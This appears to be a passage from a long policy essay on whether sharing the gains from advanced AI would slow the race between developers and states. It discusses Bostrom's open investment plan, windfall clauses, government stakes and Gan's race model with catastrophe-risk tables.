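Trying to take the larger share might also start a conflict. If a conflict would leave A with what it has today, the attempt is worth making in the slow-growing world as long as the chance of conflict is below 59 percent. In the fast-growing world the limit is 8 percent, and it would be lower if a conflict destroyed part of what A already has. Drexler concludes that trying to take everything has a negative expected gain once A accounts for the risk.

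Moving from half to 90 percent is worth the same 0.85 doublings in both columns, so gaining the larger share is as rewarding as before. But A has far more to lose by fighting. Drexler adds that most people would care more about doubling their present income than about doubling a fortune they had just received, which would make his case stronger than the logarithms imply.

With gains on this scale, the winner would also have to give up a much smaller share to lower e by the same amount. Suppose the winner of a race takes 90 percent of a 1,000-fold expansion, the loser gets 10 percent, and a disaster would leave both where they are now. If each side values its wealth by how many times it doubles, e is about 0.29. The winner would have to give up about 41 percent of the prize to bring e that low when every dollar counts equally.

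Drexler accepts that very large gains would not satisfy people who want power over others, and would only partly satisfy people who care about status. His argument depends most on security. B might be 200 times as rich as today and still have a neighbour nine times as rich, which could spend the difference on weapons. Drexler answers that good defensive systems could keep a poorer state safe beside a richer one, but he gives little argument for this. If he is wrong about defence, a state has reason to fight for the larger share however rich it expects to be.

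Decision-makers also have to expect the growth before they choose. Drexler said in 2018 that governments could not seriously discuss such prospects. He wanted experts to draft agreements in unofficial talks, so that the agreements would be ready when governments changed their minds. A state that expects AI to add only 50 percent to world output is in the left-hand column, where a larger share justifies taking a lot of risk.

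### Letting rivals own part of the winner

Nick Bostrom, who helped build the race model, has since proposed a way to give rivals a stake in each other's success. Under his plan, set out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), people and governments everywhere could buy shares in the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The companies would operate under the laws of a host country, most likely the United States. There could be several companies, as now, or one with government backing.

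In the single-company version, anyone in the world could buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Shares with ten votes or a thousand votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI, with some of the thousand-vote shares reserved for founders. Even rival governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. Bostrom would also like charities that serve all of humanity to own a significant part of the company, and he suggests a stronger board than most large companies have.

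The host government would still set safety rules and could shut down the development of more advanced models. It would give up the right to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell. To make the promise believable, its leaders would repeat it regularly, preferably in laws and treaties, and the company would put some of its data centres abroad. Bostrom also mentions data centres that run only while enough countries send a coded signal, which would be a form of power-sharing because a group of countries could stop the company.

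The single company would also get subsidies and could buy its competitors, while regulation held the rest back. This might slow the race too, but by removing competitors, which a government could do without sharing the gains.

Stakes in each other's companies would reduce states' reasons to race, but how much depends on how the states value the gains. Suppose two states each own 20 percent of the other's leading company, so each gets 80 percent of the prize if its own company wins and 20 percent if it loses. If they value every dollar equally, e is 0.75, and with a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety rises only from 0.2 to 0.27. If the gains are 1,000-fold and the states value each doubling equally, the same stakes bring e down to about 0.19, which is low enough for full safety at that lead. Bostrom's proposal could therefore increase safety a lot if states think as Drexler hopes, but very little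 if they value every dollar equally.

Bostrom expects only a modest effect on states. He says rivals would certainly not give up their own projects at present, though they might pursue them with less urgency or on a somewhat smaller scale. He thinks they might do more if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was likely to end in disaster.

#### Compared with the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

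Bostrom compares open investment with designs modelled on the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat. CERN is a physics laboratory that European states run jointly. Intelsat was a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network, with votes roughly in proportion to each member's investment and use.

| Design for AGI | Owners | Main source of money | Effect on rivals, according to Bostrom |
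|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Investors anywhere, including governments | Private investors | They get profits and some votes, so they have somewhat less reason to compete |
| Manhattan Project | One government | Taxpayers in that country | It shuts them out, so they have more reason to compete |
| CERN | Member governments | Taxpayers in the member countries | It may be more acceptable to other powers, but national projects could continue |
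| Intelsat | Member governments | Member governments, which expect a return | Members share the profits, but outsiders could build a competitor |

The Soviet Union built a competitor to Intelsat, called Intersputnik. None of the four designs by itself prevents a rival project, so each would need a separate agreement to prevent one.

Bostrom prefers open investment partly because it is close to what already exists. It relies on ordinary company law, needs no treaty to start, and suits the people who run and own today's developers. Rich and influential shareholders in many countries would also have a personal reason to oppose seizing the company. He thinks an AI version of CERN, with staff from all over the world, would struggle to keep secrets. He grants that other countries might find an AI version of Intelsat more legitimate than a foreign company, and that an American company would pay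 most of its tax to the United States.

A Manhattan Project would exclude everyone outside the United States, or 95.8 percent of humanity. Bostrom puts the project's global Gini coefficient at 0.96 if all Americans owned it equally, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 if investors worldwide could buy shares. Open investment is slightly more equal, but both figures are extremely high, and the poorest countries would own almost nothing under either design.

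Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, completes this comparison, partly from personal judgement. Algon agrees that open investment would reduce international conflict and a Manhattan Project would increase it, but expects a Manhattan Project or a CERN to discourage other projects more than open investment would. Algon also reports an objection from Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, who thinks founders and early investors have made the world more dangerous and that the proposal would let them keep an enormous reward for it. Bostrom replies that people acted under the existing rules, that blaming them is better than taking their money afterwards, and that his plan is compatible with higher taxes as long as they stay well below 100 percent.

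Dai's objection also matters for the speed of the race, because firm protection against seizure makes a founder's stake more valuable. The proposal may calm foreign investors, but it also gives the people who set the pace more to gain from winning.

The proposal assumes that a share of the profits would compensate a state for depending on someone else's technology. Bostrom himself doubts that it always would. The United States might refuse to sell its most capable systems abroad, so China could want its own even if it held many shares and fully trusted the American promise not to seize them.

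### Deals between states

Governments could also share the gains without selling anything. In the full version of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues suggest that the leading AI states promise other countries part of their financial windfall, along with useful technology. A country with little chance of winning a risky race might then gain more by accepting the offer and cutting its own AI spending than by competing.

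Suppose a country has a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize worth 100, and trying costs it 5. Racing is then worth 5 on average, so the country accepts an offer of 8 to stay out. But if it would also receive the 8 after racing and losing, racing would be worth 12.2 on average (10 from the chance of winning, plus nine-tenths of 8, minus the cost of 5), so it would race.

An unconditional share can make a country more careful, as in the Armstrong model, but may not persuade it to stop. The amount the leader must offer a country to stop rises steeply with that country's chance of winning. At 30 percent, racing is worth 25, so the leader would have to offer more than three times as much. Conditional sharing can therefore keep weak competitors out for a small share of the gains, but stopping a close rival takes a much larger one.

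Dennis and colleagues also propose making AI's benefits conditional on joining international safety agreements. Every country gains if all follow the same standards, but each may be tempted to ignore them and build up its own industry. Access to the benefits would give each country a reason to comply. They cite as a precedent Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the dangers.

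The effect of sharing depends heavily on what the leader shares. In the Armstrong model, safety is D/e, where D is the leader's lead and e is the enmity between rivals, so a smaller lead reduces safety for a given e. If the leader gives its rival technology that halves both e and the lead, safety doesn't change. Sharing money avoids this problem unless the rival spends it on AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology could also draw in a country that would otherwise have stayed out of the race.

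Sharing could also lengthen the leader's lead. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, the forum writer michel (2024) describes this as one benefit the American government could get from sharing money or monitored access to its best models. It might offer competitors defensive AI systems if they stop their most dangerous projects and don't steal its models, and offer allies protection or money if they help keep advanced chips away from competitors. In the same formula, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 does as much for safety as halving e.

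This plan assumes that the United States would use its longer lead to work on safety. In the model, the leader does so automatically because it fears a disaster as much as anyone and gains nothing by winning more easily. A real government might use the extra time to get further ahead, especially if it feared that its competitors would restart their projects.

A competitor would also have to worry that, if it gave up its own programme and the United States then became overwhelmingly powerful, it would have no way to insist on receiving what it was owed. According to the post, money might therefore not be enough for a country like China, and the United States might have to offer it a say in how the most advanced US systems are developed and used.

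## The view that sharing the gains would not slow the race, or would speed it up

Critics of the sharing argument doubt that money could make losing the race nearly as good as winning it. They mostly accept that if it could, few developers would cut safety in order to win. Some also think an attempt to share the gains would give developers and governments new reasons to hurry.

### Control is harder to share than money

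A government can give other countries half its AI profits much more easily than it can give them half the control over its most powerful systems. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why control might matter more. Whoever builds AGI first decides whose instructions it follows. If AGI quickly led to far more capable systems, the project that owned them might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm everyone else, which would effectively make it a world government.

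Forethought, a research organisation, calls this speculative. It thinks a company is less likely than a government to get that far, because the company's own government could take it over first. But countries that saw a rival government getting close might steal its model, attack its data centres or cut safety in their own projects. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race game also chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

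The Armstrong model can show how much this limits sharing. Suppose the prize is worth 100, half of it money and half control. If the winner keeps everything, e is 1, and a leader ahead by 0.2 has a safety level of 0.2. If the two sides split the money equally but the winner keeps control, the winner has 75 and the loser has 25, so e falls to 0.67 and safety rises to only 0.3. If they could also divide control, with 30 for the winner and 20 for the loser, e would fall to 0.18 and the leader could be completely safe.

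Forethought thinks governments could divide control to some extent. It suggests a project run by several democracies with fixed, weighted votes, under interim terms they would have to renegotiate after some years, as Intelsat's members did. But a share of the votes can give a country much more or less power than it appears to. Under simple majority voting, a country with 40 percent of the votes in a two-member project loses every disagreement. If three members have 45, 35 and 20 percent, any two can outvote the third, so the smallest has as much power as the largest. A country worried about losing control should therefore care more about who the other members are, or whether it has a veto, than about its exact percentage.

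The proposal also does the least for China, the rival that most worries the United States. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power, so it would offer them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty instead. China would still have to trust people it could not outvote to keep those commitments.

Another reply is that there may be no winner who controls everything. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that several countries or companies might reach advanced AI at about the same time, or that it might spread through spying and independent discovery. Money would then be a larger part of what was at stake, and sharing it would do more to slow the race. But governments would have to believe that no single winner would control everything while they were still deciding how fast to go.

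### A windfall clause that makes the prize bigger

Bova and colleagues assumed that the winner and loser of a race would value the winner's donations equally. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), the forum writer Larks argues that the winner's chief executive would in practice choose where the money went, and that this could make the race worse.

Ben West, a commenter on the post, summarised the argument in numbers that Larks accepted. A chief executive who owns 10 percent of a company gets 10 percent of its profits. If a clause gives half the profits to charity, the executive's own share falls to 5 percent, but he or she also directs the 50 percent given away. The executive can't spend that money on personal luxuries, but Larks thinks very rich people with political interests would find it about as useful as their own. On these figures, the clause makes winning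 more attractive to any executive who values a dollar to give away at more than ten cents of personal money.

An executive who lost the race would see a competitor spend trillions of dollars on causes the executive might detest. The executive's savings would also do worse, because they probably include shares in the winning company.

In the table, total profit is 100 and each executive owns a tenth of their own company. They value a donated dollar at 50 cents if it goes to a cause they like and at nothing otherwise. Each also has other things worth 10, which only a disaster would destroy. The last column uses the Armstrong formula with a lead of 0.2.

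| | Winning executive | Losing executive | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 20 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Clause, and the winner chooses causes the loser doesn't care about | 40 | 10 | 0.27 |
| Clause, and the money goes to causes both like | 40 | 35 | 1 |

Larks proposes naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. Options include everyone on Earth (through equal cash payments), the US federal government, and investors in all the companies building AGI, though Larks thinks this last option would probably break antitrust law.

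Commenters raised several objections:

- One pointed out that the original windfall proposal sends the money to a trust that the developer doesn't control, so it is wrong to say the chief executive would spend it. Larks replied that the post was really about how companies would carry out the idea in practice, and that no company seemed to have set up a legally binding trust.
- Another asked whether oversight by the board would solve the problem. Larks expected boards to stop gross abuses but otherwise leave executives a lot of freedom, since the founders of technology companies often hold shares with extra votes or fill the board with friends.
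- The commenter who mentioned the trust also suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their shares. Larks agreed that this would give executives less reason to race. But shareholders who already give to charity could simply give less of their own money, which would make the clause almost meaningless for them.

The point about the trust seems to me a correct reading of the proposal, so Larks's criticism applies only to badly drafted clauses. It still matters, because a developer that wrote its own clause would have a strong incentive to keep control of the money.

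### New competitors, and the case for having fewer

Sharing technology can turn a recipient into a competitor. In the Armstrong model, adding three teams to a two-team race roughly cancels the benefit of halving e, the enmity between teams. Gan also finds that each developer races harder when there are more developers. Some people therefore want fewer projects, even if that leaves more power with those that remain.

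*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores a partnership between companies and governments, led by the United States and its allies. Chip makers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to no one else. Private developers could join the partnership, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

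Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) goes through the trade-off in more detail.

| | Why one project might be better | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | No other Western project to beat | Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain several projects |
| Racing with China | Pooled computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave time to slow down later | China might centralise too, and a project meant to beat China would be politically hard to pause |
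| Theft of models | Fewer systems to protect, with more money to protect them | Thieves would have more to gain and might strike earlier |
| Concentration of power | Rules could limit what the project does | It would have no Western competitors and would work more closely with the government |

Competition can also improve safety. Developers look for faults in each other's systems, and they publish safety research partly to appear more responsible than their rivals. If there were only one project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, so a hidden loyalty in its models would probably be harder to find.

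A single project would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else with worse AI. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But rival developers have to sell good products to stay in business, while a single project would do so only under a policy that the people in charge could reverse.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it describes the question as very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on its view that governments could regulate the worst effects of racing between Western developers. Someone who doubts this, or who thinks people are much more likely to lose control of AI than to use it to set up a dictatorship, could reasonably prefer one project.

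These arguments don't apply to sharing money with countries that agree to stay out of the race, since such payments reduce the number of competitors. Even sharing technology might slow the race if developers shared all of it. In Gan's model, if every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace set by a common rule. Real developers publish late and keep a lot secret, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors. So the objection applies best to partial sharing of technology, which is the most likely kind.

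### A government with money in the race

A government that owns part of the leading developers gains when they grow. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half the shares of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax (Avi-Yonah, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, 2026). President Trump has discussed smaller, voluntary stakes. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), even a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow.

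Government stakes in AI companies have opponents on both the left and the right. Senator Angus King told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that a stake would create a "built-in conflict of interest" whenever the government considered a rule that might reduce profits. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, worry that regulators would hesitate to enforce such rules. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the plan's aims but expect public ownership to encourage the government to remove regulations and promote AI even where it is a poor fit. Latitude Media adds that a government that owned part of these companies would no longer be neutral about giving them cheap electricity quickly.

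A small stake in AI developers would add little to the financial interest the government already has in their profits, while Senator Sanders's plan, which would give the government half the shares, would nearly triple it. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. If a limit on speed cost developers $10 billion a year in taxable profit, the government would lose $2.1 billion in tax revenue. Its total loss would be about $2.5 billion if it also held a 5 percent stake, the size that Sam Altman of OpenAI has floated according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, and about $6 billion if it held half the shares. If the government paid its half of the profits to citizens, the same limit would cost each American about $12 a year.

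The history of tobacco offers some evidence for this view. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion in a lawsuit over "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The company warned that it might then miss a $2.5 billion payment to the states under a 1998 settlement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*, the attorneys general of 37 states asked the judge to lower the bond. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General said the states wanted to protect public programmes that depended on the money, not to help the company. The judge cut the bond to $6.8 billion, as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris’ Appeal Bond* reported.

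The states had sued tobacco companies, and within five years they were helping to keep one of them solvent, but they also kept trying to reduce smoking. Governing reports that 21 states had raised tobacco taxes the year before, and that Washington spent some of the settlement money on prevention programmes, which it credited with helping to cut smoking among the oldest high-school students by 36 percent.

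Government ownership may create a stronger conflict of interest. Ethiopia's government owned the country's only tobacco producer until 2016, and *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists this among the reasons the country took 11 years to ratify the international treaty on tobacco control.

Konisky and Teodoro also compared thousands of public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to break clean-air rules, and 20 percent less likely to be fined when they did. This supports the fear that governments go easy on what they own. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because public utilities often break rules when voters refuse to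 pay for repairs, a problem OpenAI does not have.

People's Policy Project (2026) replies that critics of state ownership make contradictory objections, since some say the government would interfere too much and others say it would care only about profit. It argues that the result depends on what officials want, and that ownership lets them act faster and more precisely than regulation does. For example, the US government used a special share in U.S. Steel to keep a plant in Illinois open. This shows that the power is real, but saving jobs is popular, and slowing a profitable company might not be. People's Policy Project also says Trump shut down Anthropic's Fable model even though the government owned none of the company, which suggests that a government can slow developers without buying shares.

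I think a better argument for ownership is that a government that owned half of every leading developer would not care which of them won. It could use its votes to slow them all, and none would lose ground to the others. It would still want them to beat foreign companies, though, so ownership would do much more to slow the race between American developers than the race against China.

Norway's experience offers some support to both sides. Sanders and Schneier blame the country's dependence on oil companies for holding back action on climate change. But Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil industry since 1991, when the state owned all of the company now called Equinor. The state accepted costly rules on how oil was produced, but the country kept producing a great deal of it. A government that owned AI companies might likewise be more willing to accept safety rules than to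 slow down.

Independent managers can protect a public fund from some political pressure, although the Hoover Institution notes that even Norway's fund faces regular disputes over how to use its shares. Sanders and Schneier would rather tax AI companies and have public institutions build their own AI models. That would keep the government out of company boardrooms, but governments can come to depend on an industry's payments without owning shares in it, as the tobacco states did. A tax on data centres' electricity also brings in more money as more data centres are built.

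### A public with less reason to object

People who expect AI to take their jobs may vote for strict regulation or oppose new data centres. If they expected a share of the profits, they might object less, and developers could go faster. Sharing the gains would give racers less reason to fear losing, but it would also reduce the fears of people who might otherwise have slowed the race.

Many technology leaders answer public anger by promising shared abundance rather than slower development or wealth taxes, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Critics suspect their motives. *Congress should create a public AI wealth fund* predicts that the industry will use basic income and similar payments as a "release valve" for the anger of displaced workers. The LPE Project, which covers law and political economy, published a related argument that promises of basic income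 make automation look inevitable and so hide the decisions behind it. Sanders and Schneier think AI billionaires are open to giving up shares because they expect favourable policies worth more in return.

The best evidence against this argument is that people want to regulate AI for reasons other than money. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports strong support for regulation in all seven countries it surveyed. Support was higher among people who thought AI was very risky. It also rose with income, whereas the argument suggests richer people would worry less. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it didn't test whether someone who began receiving an AI dividend would change their mind.

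Fear of poverty is also a poor way to slow AI development. Angry workers might win a law that protects truck drivers' jobs, which would do nothing to slow research on more capable models. And leaving people without an income so that they keep resisting AI would harm them for the sake of everyone else's safety.

### A common rule, with distribution as a separate question

Critics who care mainly about the race would rather limit its speed directly. Gan's version is a common rule that caps the share of computing power each developer may use to make more capable models, leaving the rest for customers and safety research. In his illustrative calibration, the rule lengthens the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists from 18 months to 69 months. Because the developers all slow down together, none of them loses its place in the race,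 however large the prize is.

Slowing the race and sharing the gains fairly call for different payments, which is a good reason to treat them separately. The most efficient way to slow a race is to pay the losing developer, whose owners may already be rich, while a fair policy would pay people who need the money. A policy that tries to do both will probably do one of them badly. Larks says the post's main concern is existential risk and equality is secondary, and Sanders and Schneier also want separate policies for sharing wealth and steering AI. People may have a just claim to part of the gains whether or not paying them slows the race.

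A developer that secretly broke the rule would still improve its chance of winning, so someone would have to monitor computing power closely. Competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down could also face antitrust claims. Gan thinks the law could distinguish an agreement on the pace of research from one on prices, but he doesn't show that an exemption would be harmless. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed.

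Sharing could make a common rule easier to enforce. In the example with two developers and a prize of 60, each gets 45 if both hold back and 56 if it alone speeds up, so the expected penalty must exceed 11 to deter cheating. If the winner must pay the loser 10, cheating brings only 49, and an expected penalty above 4 is enough.

### What poorer countries would receive

When countries share AI's benefits as part of a bargain, they give other countries a share because of what those countries could do to them. The share needed to keep a country out of the race rises with its chance of winning. Most poor countries have no chance of winning, so they have nothing to bargain with and may receive nothing.

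Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that sharing the benefits of AI tends to leave poorer countries dependent. They compare it to foreign aid that serves the rivalry between the United States and China. Poorer countries have to choose a supplier, and the supplier gains influence over them.

Wiaterek and Snoeij also give two precedents. Poorer countries have provided genetic material for medical research in rich countries, but despite several international agreements, they have usually not received the benefits, such as products for use in pandemics. The United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, yet poorer countries still lag far behind in using space technology for their own economies.

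Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that poorer countries look for bargaining power they already have instead of waiting for an offer. India, for example, is OpenAI's second-largest market and might demand access to the best models and the means to develop such systems locally. Regional alliances might help smaller countries do the same. It is unclear how much leverage this would give them, and Wiaterek and Snoeij call for more research on it.

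These demands could conflict with the wish for fewer racers, since a country that can develop its own frontier models might join the race. But a country can become much less dependent on foreign suppliers without that ability. If it has the weights of an older model and enough computers to run them, no supplier can switch that model off, and the country is still far from competing with OpenAI.

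## How much of the racing comes from the prize

Sharing the prize can remove only the racing that the prize causes. If developers would go nearly as fast without the prize, dividing it differently would slow them little. Gan's model of three competing developers separates the prize from their other reasons to hurry and estimates the effect of each. The estimates depend on inputs that nobody has measured, but the formula behind them still shows which kinds of sharing could slow a race.

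### When a developer stops speeding up

In the model, each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making more capable models. With a larger share, its AI surpasses human scientists sooner. Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also leaves everyone exposed for longer to models that are already dangerous. In Gan's main case, the extra safety research matters more than the longer exposure, so delay reduces the danger.

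He measures danger by adding up the hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe. A total of 0.12 means an 11 percent chance of catastrophe, and a total of 1.39 means 75 percent. V is how much this total falls for each month that all the developers delay. In the main case, V is larger when they are going faster.

Suppose one of N developers speeds up enough to finish a month earlier.

- The total hazard rises by V/N, because this developer does only one Nth of the industry's work.
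- The developer gets its money a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
- Its chance of winning improves, which is worth k × (N − 1) × p / N. Here p is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, and k measures how much a head start helps.

The developer keeps speeding up until the added hazard cancels out the two gains. Multiplying by N gives the point at which all of them stop:

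V = N × r + k × (N − 1) × p

Under a common rule, the developers speed up or slow down together. One of them wins the prize at any speed, and together they bear all the hazard, so the best common speed is the one at which V = r.

Gan assumes three developers and a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. The prize is half of what the developers have at stake, so p is 0.50. With k at 0.075, a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

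| Part of the racing condition | Why it speeds developers up | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| r | They want the money sooner | 0.25 |
| (N − 1) × r | Each counts only a third of the hazard | 0.50 |
| k × (N − 1) × p | Each wants to win the prize | 7.5 |
| Total | | 8.25 |

A racing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if it would cut the industry's total hazard by at least 0.0825, whereas under a common rule a cut of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the delay.

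### The race without a prize

Gan calculates what would happen if a head start no longer helped anyone win, and what would happen if each developer counted all the hazard from its own research. The 37-month figure in the table comes from his formula for arrival dates.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months until AI surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
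| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all its own hazard | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If developers already took into account all the danger they create, removing the contest would lower the risk only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of that improvement. The contest's share depends on whether it is removed first or second because the contest and the ignored danger multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

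The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation for a race with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest then accounts for 69 percent of the improvement if that change is made first and 20 percent if it is made second, an average of 44 percent. If the chance of catastrophe were below about 12 percent, impatience and the uncounted hazard alone would push developers past the assumed speed, leaving none of that speed to attribute to the prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, although those answers were not about a full-speed race.

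These percentages depend on an assumption and don't measure why developers race. Gan assumes that developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses k so that the model produces that figure. The prize's share is therefore all the speed that impatience and the uncounted hazard don't explain. If developers also hurry because they enjoy the work, want power or fear China, that share includes the effect of those motives.

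The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the race took less than about 13 months, no value of k would reproduce the assumed speed. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. In its model, each developer picks one speed and never changes it, so no developer can slow down in return for a rival doing the same.

Developers also have to devote a fixed 5 percent of their computing power to safety. Gan tests this assumption by requiring 25 percent from everyone. The risk falls only to 54 percent, because the developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. A common rule with the same share for safety would lower the risk to 4 percent.

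The best common rule in the model nearly stops capability research, which no government is likely to order. A rule that delays AI by no more than 12 months would lower the risk to 47 percent.

### What a levy on developers would do

Gan doesn't calculate the effect of sharing the gains, but his formula can be used to do so. Suppose each developer keeps something worth 1 whether it wins or loses, and the winner gets a further 3. The total is 6, and the prize is half of it. The table shows the effect of a two-thirds levy (either a tax or a windfall clause) on different parts of that total, with the money going to the public. The risks are Gan's own results for each value of p.

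| What the two-thirds levy applies to | Value kept by each developer | Prize | p | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Everything | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Only the prize | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 49% |
| Only the value kept win or lose | 0.33 | 3 | 0.75 | 81% |

An equal levy on everything does not slow the race at all. It cuts the payoff from every possible speed by two-thirds, so the speed that was best before is still best. A government could take half the shares of every developer and pay the dividends to citizens, and the developers would have exactly the same reason to race. (It could still use its votes to slow them, but that is a different policy.)

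A levy on the prize alone lowers the risk to 49 percent and lengthens the race to about 29 months, which is close to what the 12-month rule achieves. Windfall clauses resemble such a levy because they take a share only of extremely large profits. But a tax on ordinary business would make the race faster if the eventual winner could avoid it, because it would reduce what developers have to lose without reducing what they could win.

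The result for the equal levy assumes that the levy applies to everything the developers care about. If half of what they keep whether they win or lose is not money, such as their own lives, a two-thirds levy on all the money would lower p to 0.33, and the risk would be between 53 and 66 percent. But if half the prize were power that could not be levied, a two-thirds levy on the rest of the prize would lower p only to 0.40, and the risk would be about 66 percent.

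#### Paying the losing developers

In the simple race between two developers, giving part of the prize to the loser worked much better than giving it to the public. The same is true here. If the winner gives up 1 of the 3 it won, split equally between the two losers, it ends up with 3 and each loser with 1.5. The gap between winning and losing is then 1.5 out of a total of 6, so p is 0.25. The winner would have to give the public twice as much to get the same result.

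| Chance of catastrophe | Share of the prize given up, if it goes to the public | Share given up, if the losing developers split it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | None |
| 66% | 32% | 13% |
| 49% | 67% | 33% |
| 33% | 85% | 49% |
| 12% | 100% | 67% |

In the last row, winning is worth no more than losing. The risk is still twice what it would be under a common rule, because each developer still ignores most of the hazard it adds. In the less dangerous case, removing the whole reward for winning would lower the risk from 25 percent to about 10 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule.

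If Gan's inputs are roughly right, sharing could slow the race a great deal, but only by removing a large part of the difference between winning and losing. The small stakes and ordinary profit taxes that are easiest to pass would do almost nothing. Similarly, in the Armstrong model, giving the loser a tenth of the prize added very little safety.

### How the number of developers changes the race

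Gan finds that with two developers instead of three, the risk falls from 75 to 53 percent and the race takes about 28 months. With four, developers spend all the computing power they can on capability research, and the risk rises to 81 percent. Removing one of three developers would do almost as much for safety as taking two-thirds of the prize. This calculation assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, individual developers may slow down as the industry grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

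These results help test the objection that paying losers would attract new competitors. Suppose the winner always gives a third of the prize to the losers, who split it equally. With three developers, the risk is 49 percent. By the same formulas, it would stay below 75 percent with four or five developers but return to about 74 to 80 percent with six, depending on whether each newcomer adds its own danger. The objection is therefore serious if anyone who enters can receive payments, and much weaker if only the existing developers can.

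Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, whereas Gan fixes spending on safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely.

They also find a critical number of firms above which companies race even though they expect the outcome to be bad for them. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Five firms are racing, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. In a catastrophe, every firm loses 100, including any that stayed out. Otherwise, each racing firm has an equal chance of winning a prize of 100. Each can expect 8 from the prize and −60 from the danger, for a total of −52. If one firm leaves, the risk falls only to 58 percent, so that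 firm can expect −58. Every firm therefore stays in, although all five would prefer that nobody raced.

Dziuda gives the same explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. That explanation could also account for why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep spending billions on AI. Their firms might support a rule that binds everyone even if they are no more generous than their rivals.

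In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AI, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to the University of Chicago article, more resources can make a small industry safer because firms can invest in both speed and safety. A government levy on a few developers while they are still racing could therefore leave them with less to spend on safety, whereas a claim on the winner's later profits would not.

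#### When one developer slows down first

The models differ on how much one developer can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slowly, because its competitors should then slow down too. In Gan's main case, when one developer adopts the pace that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring.

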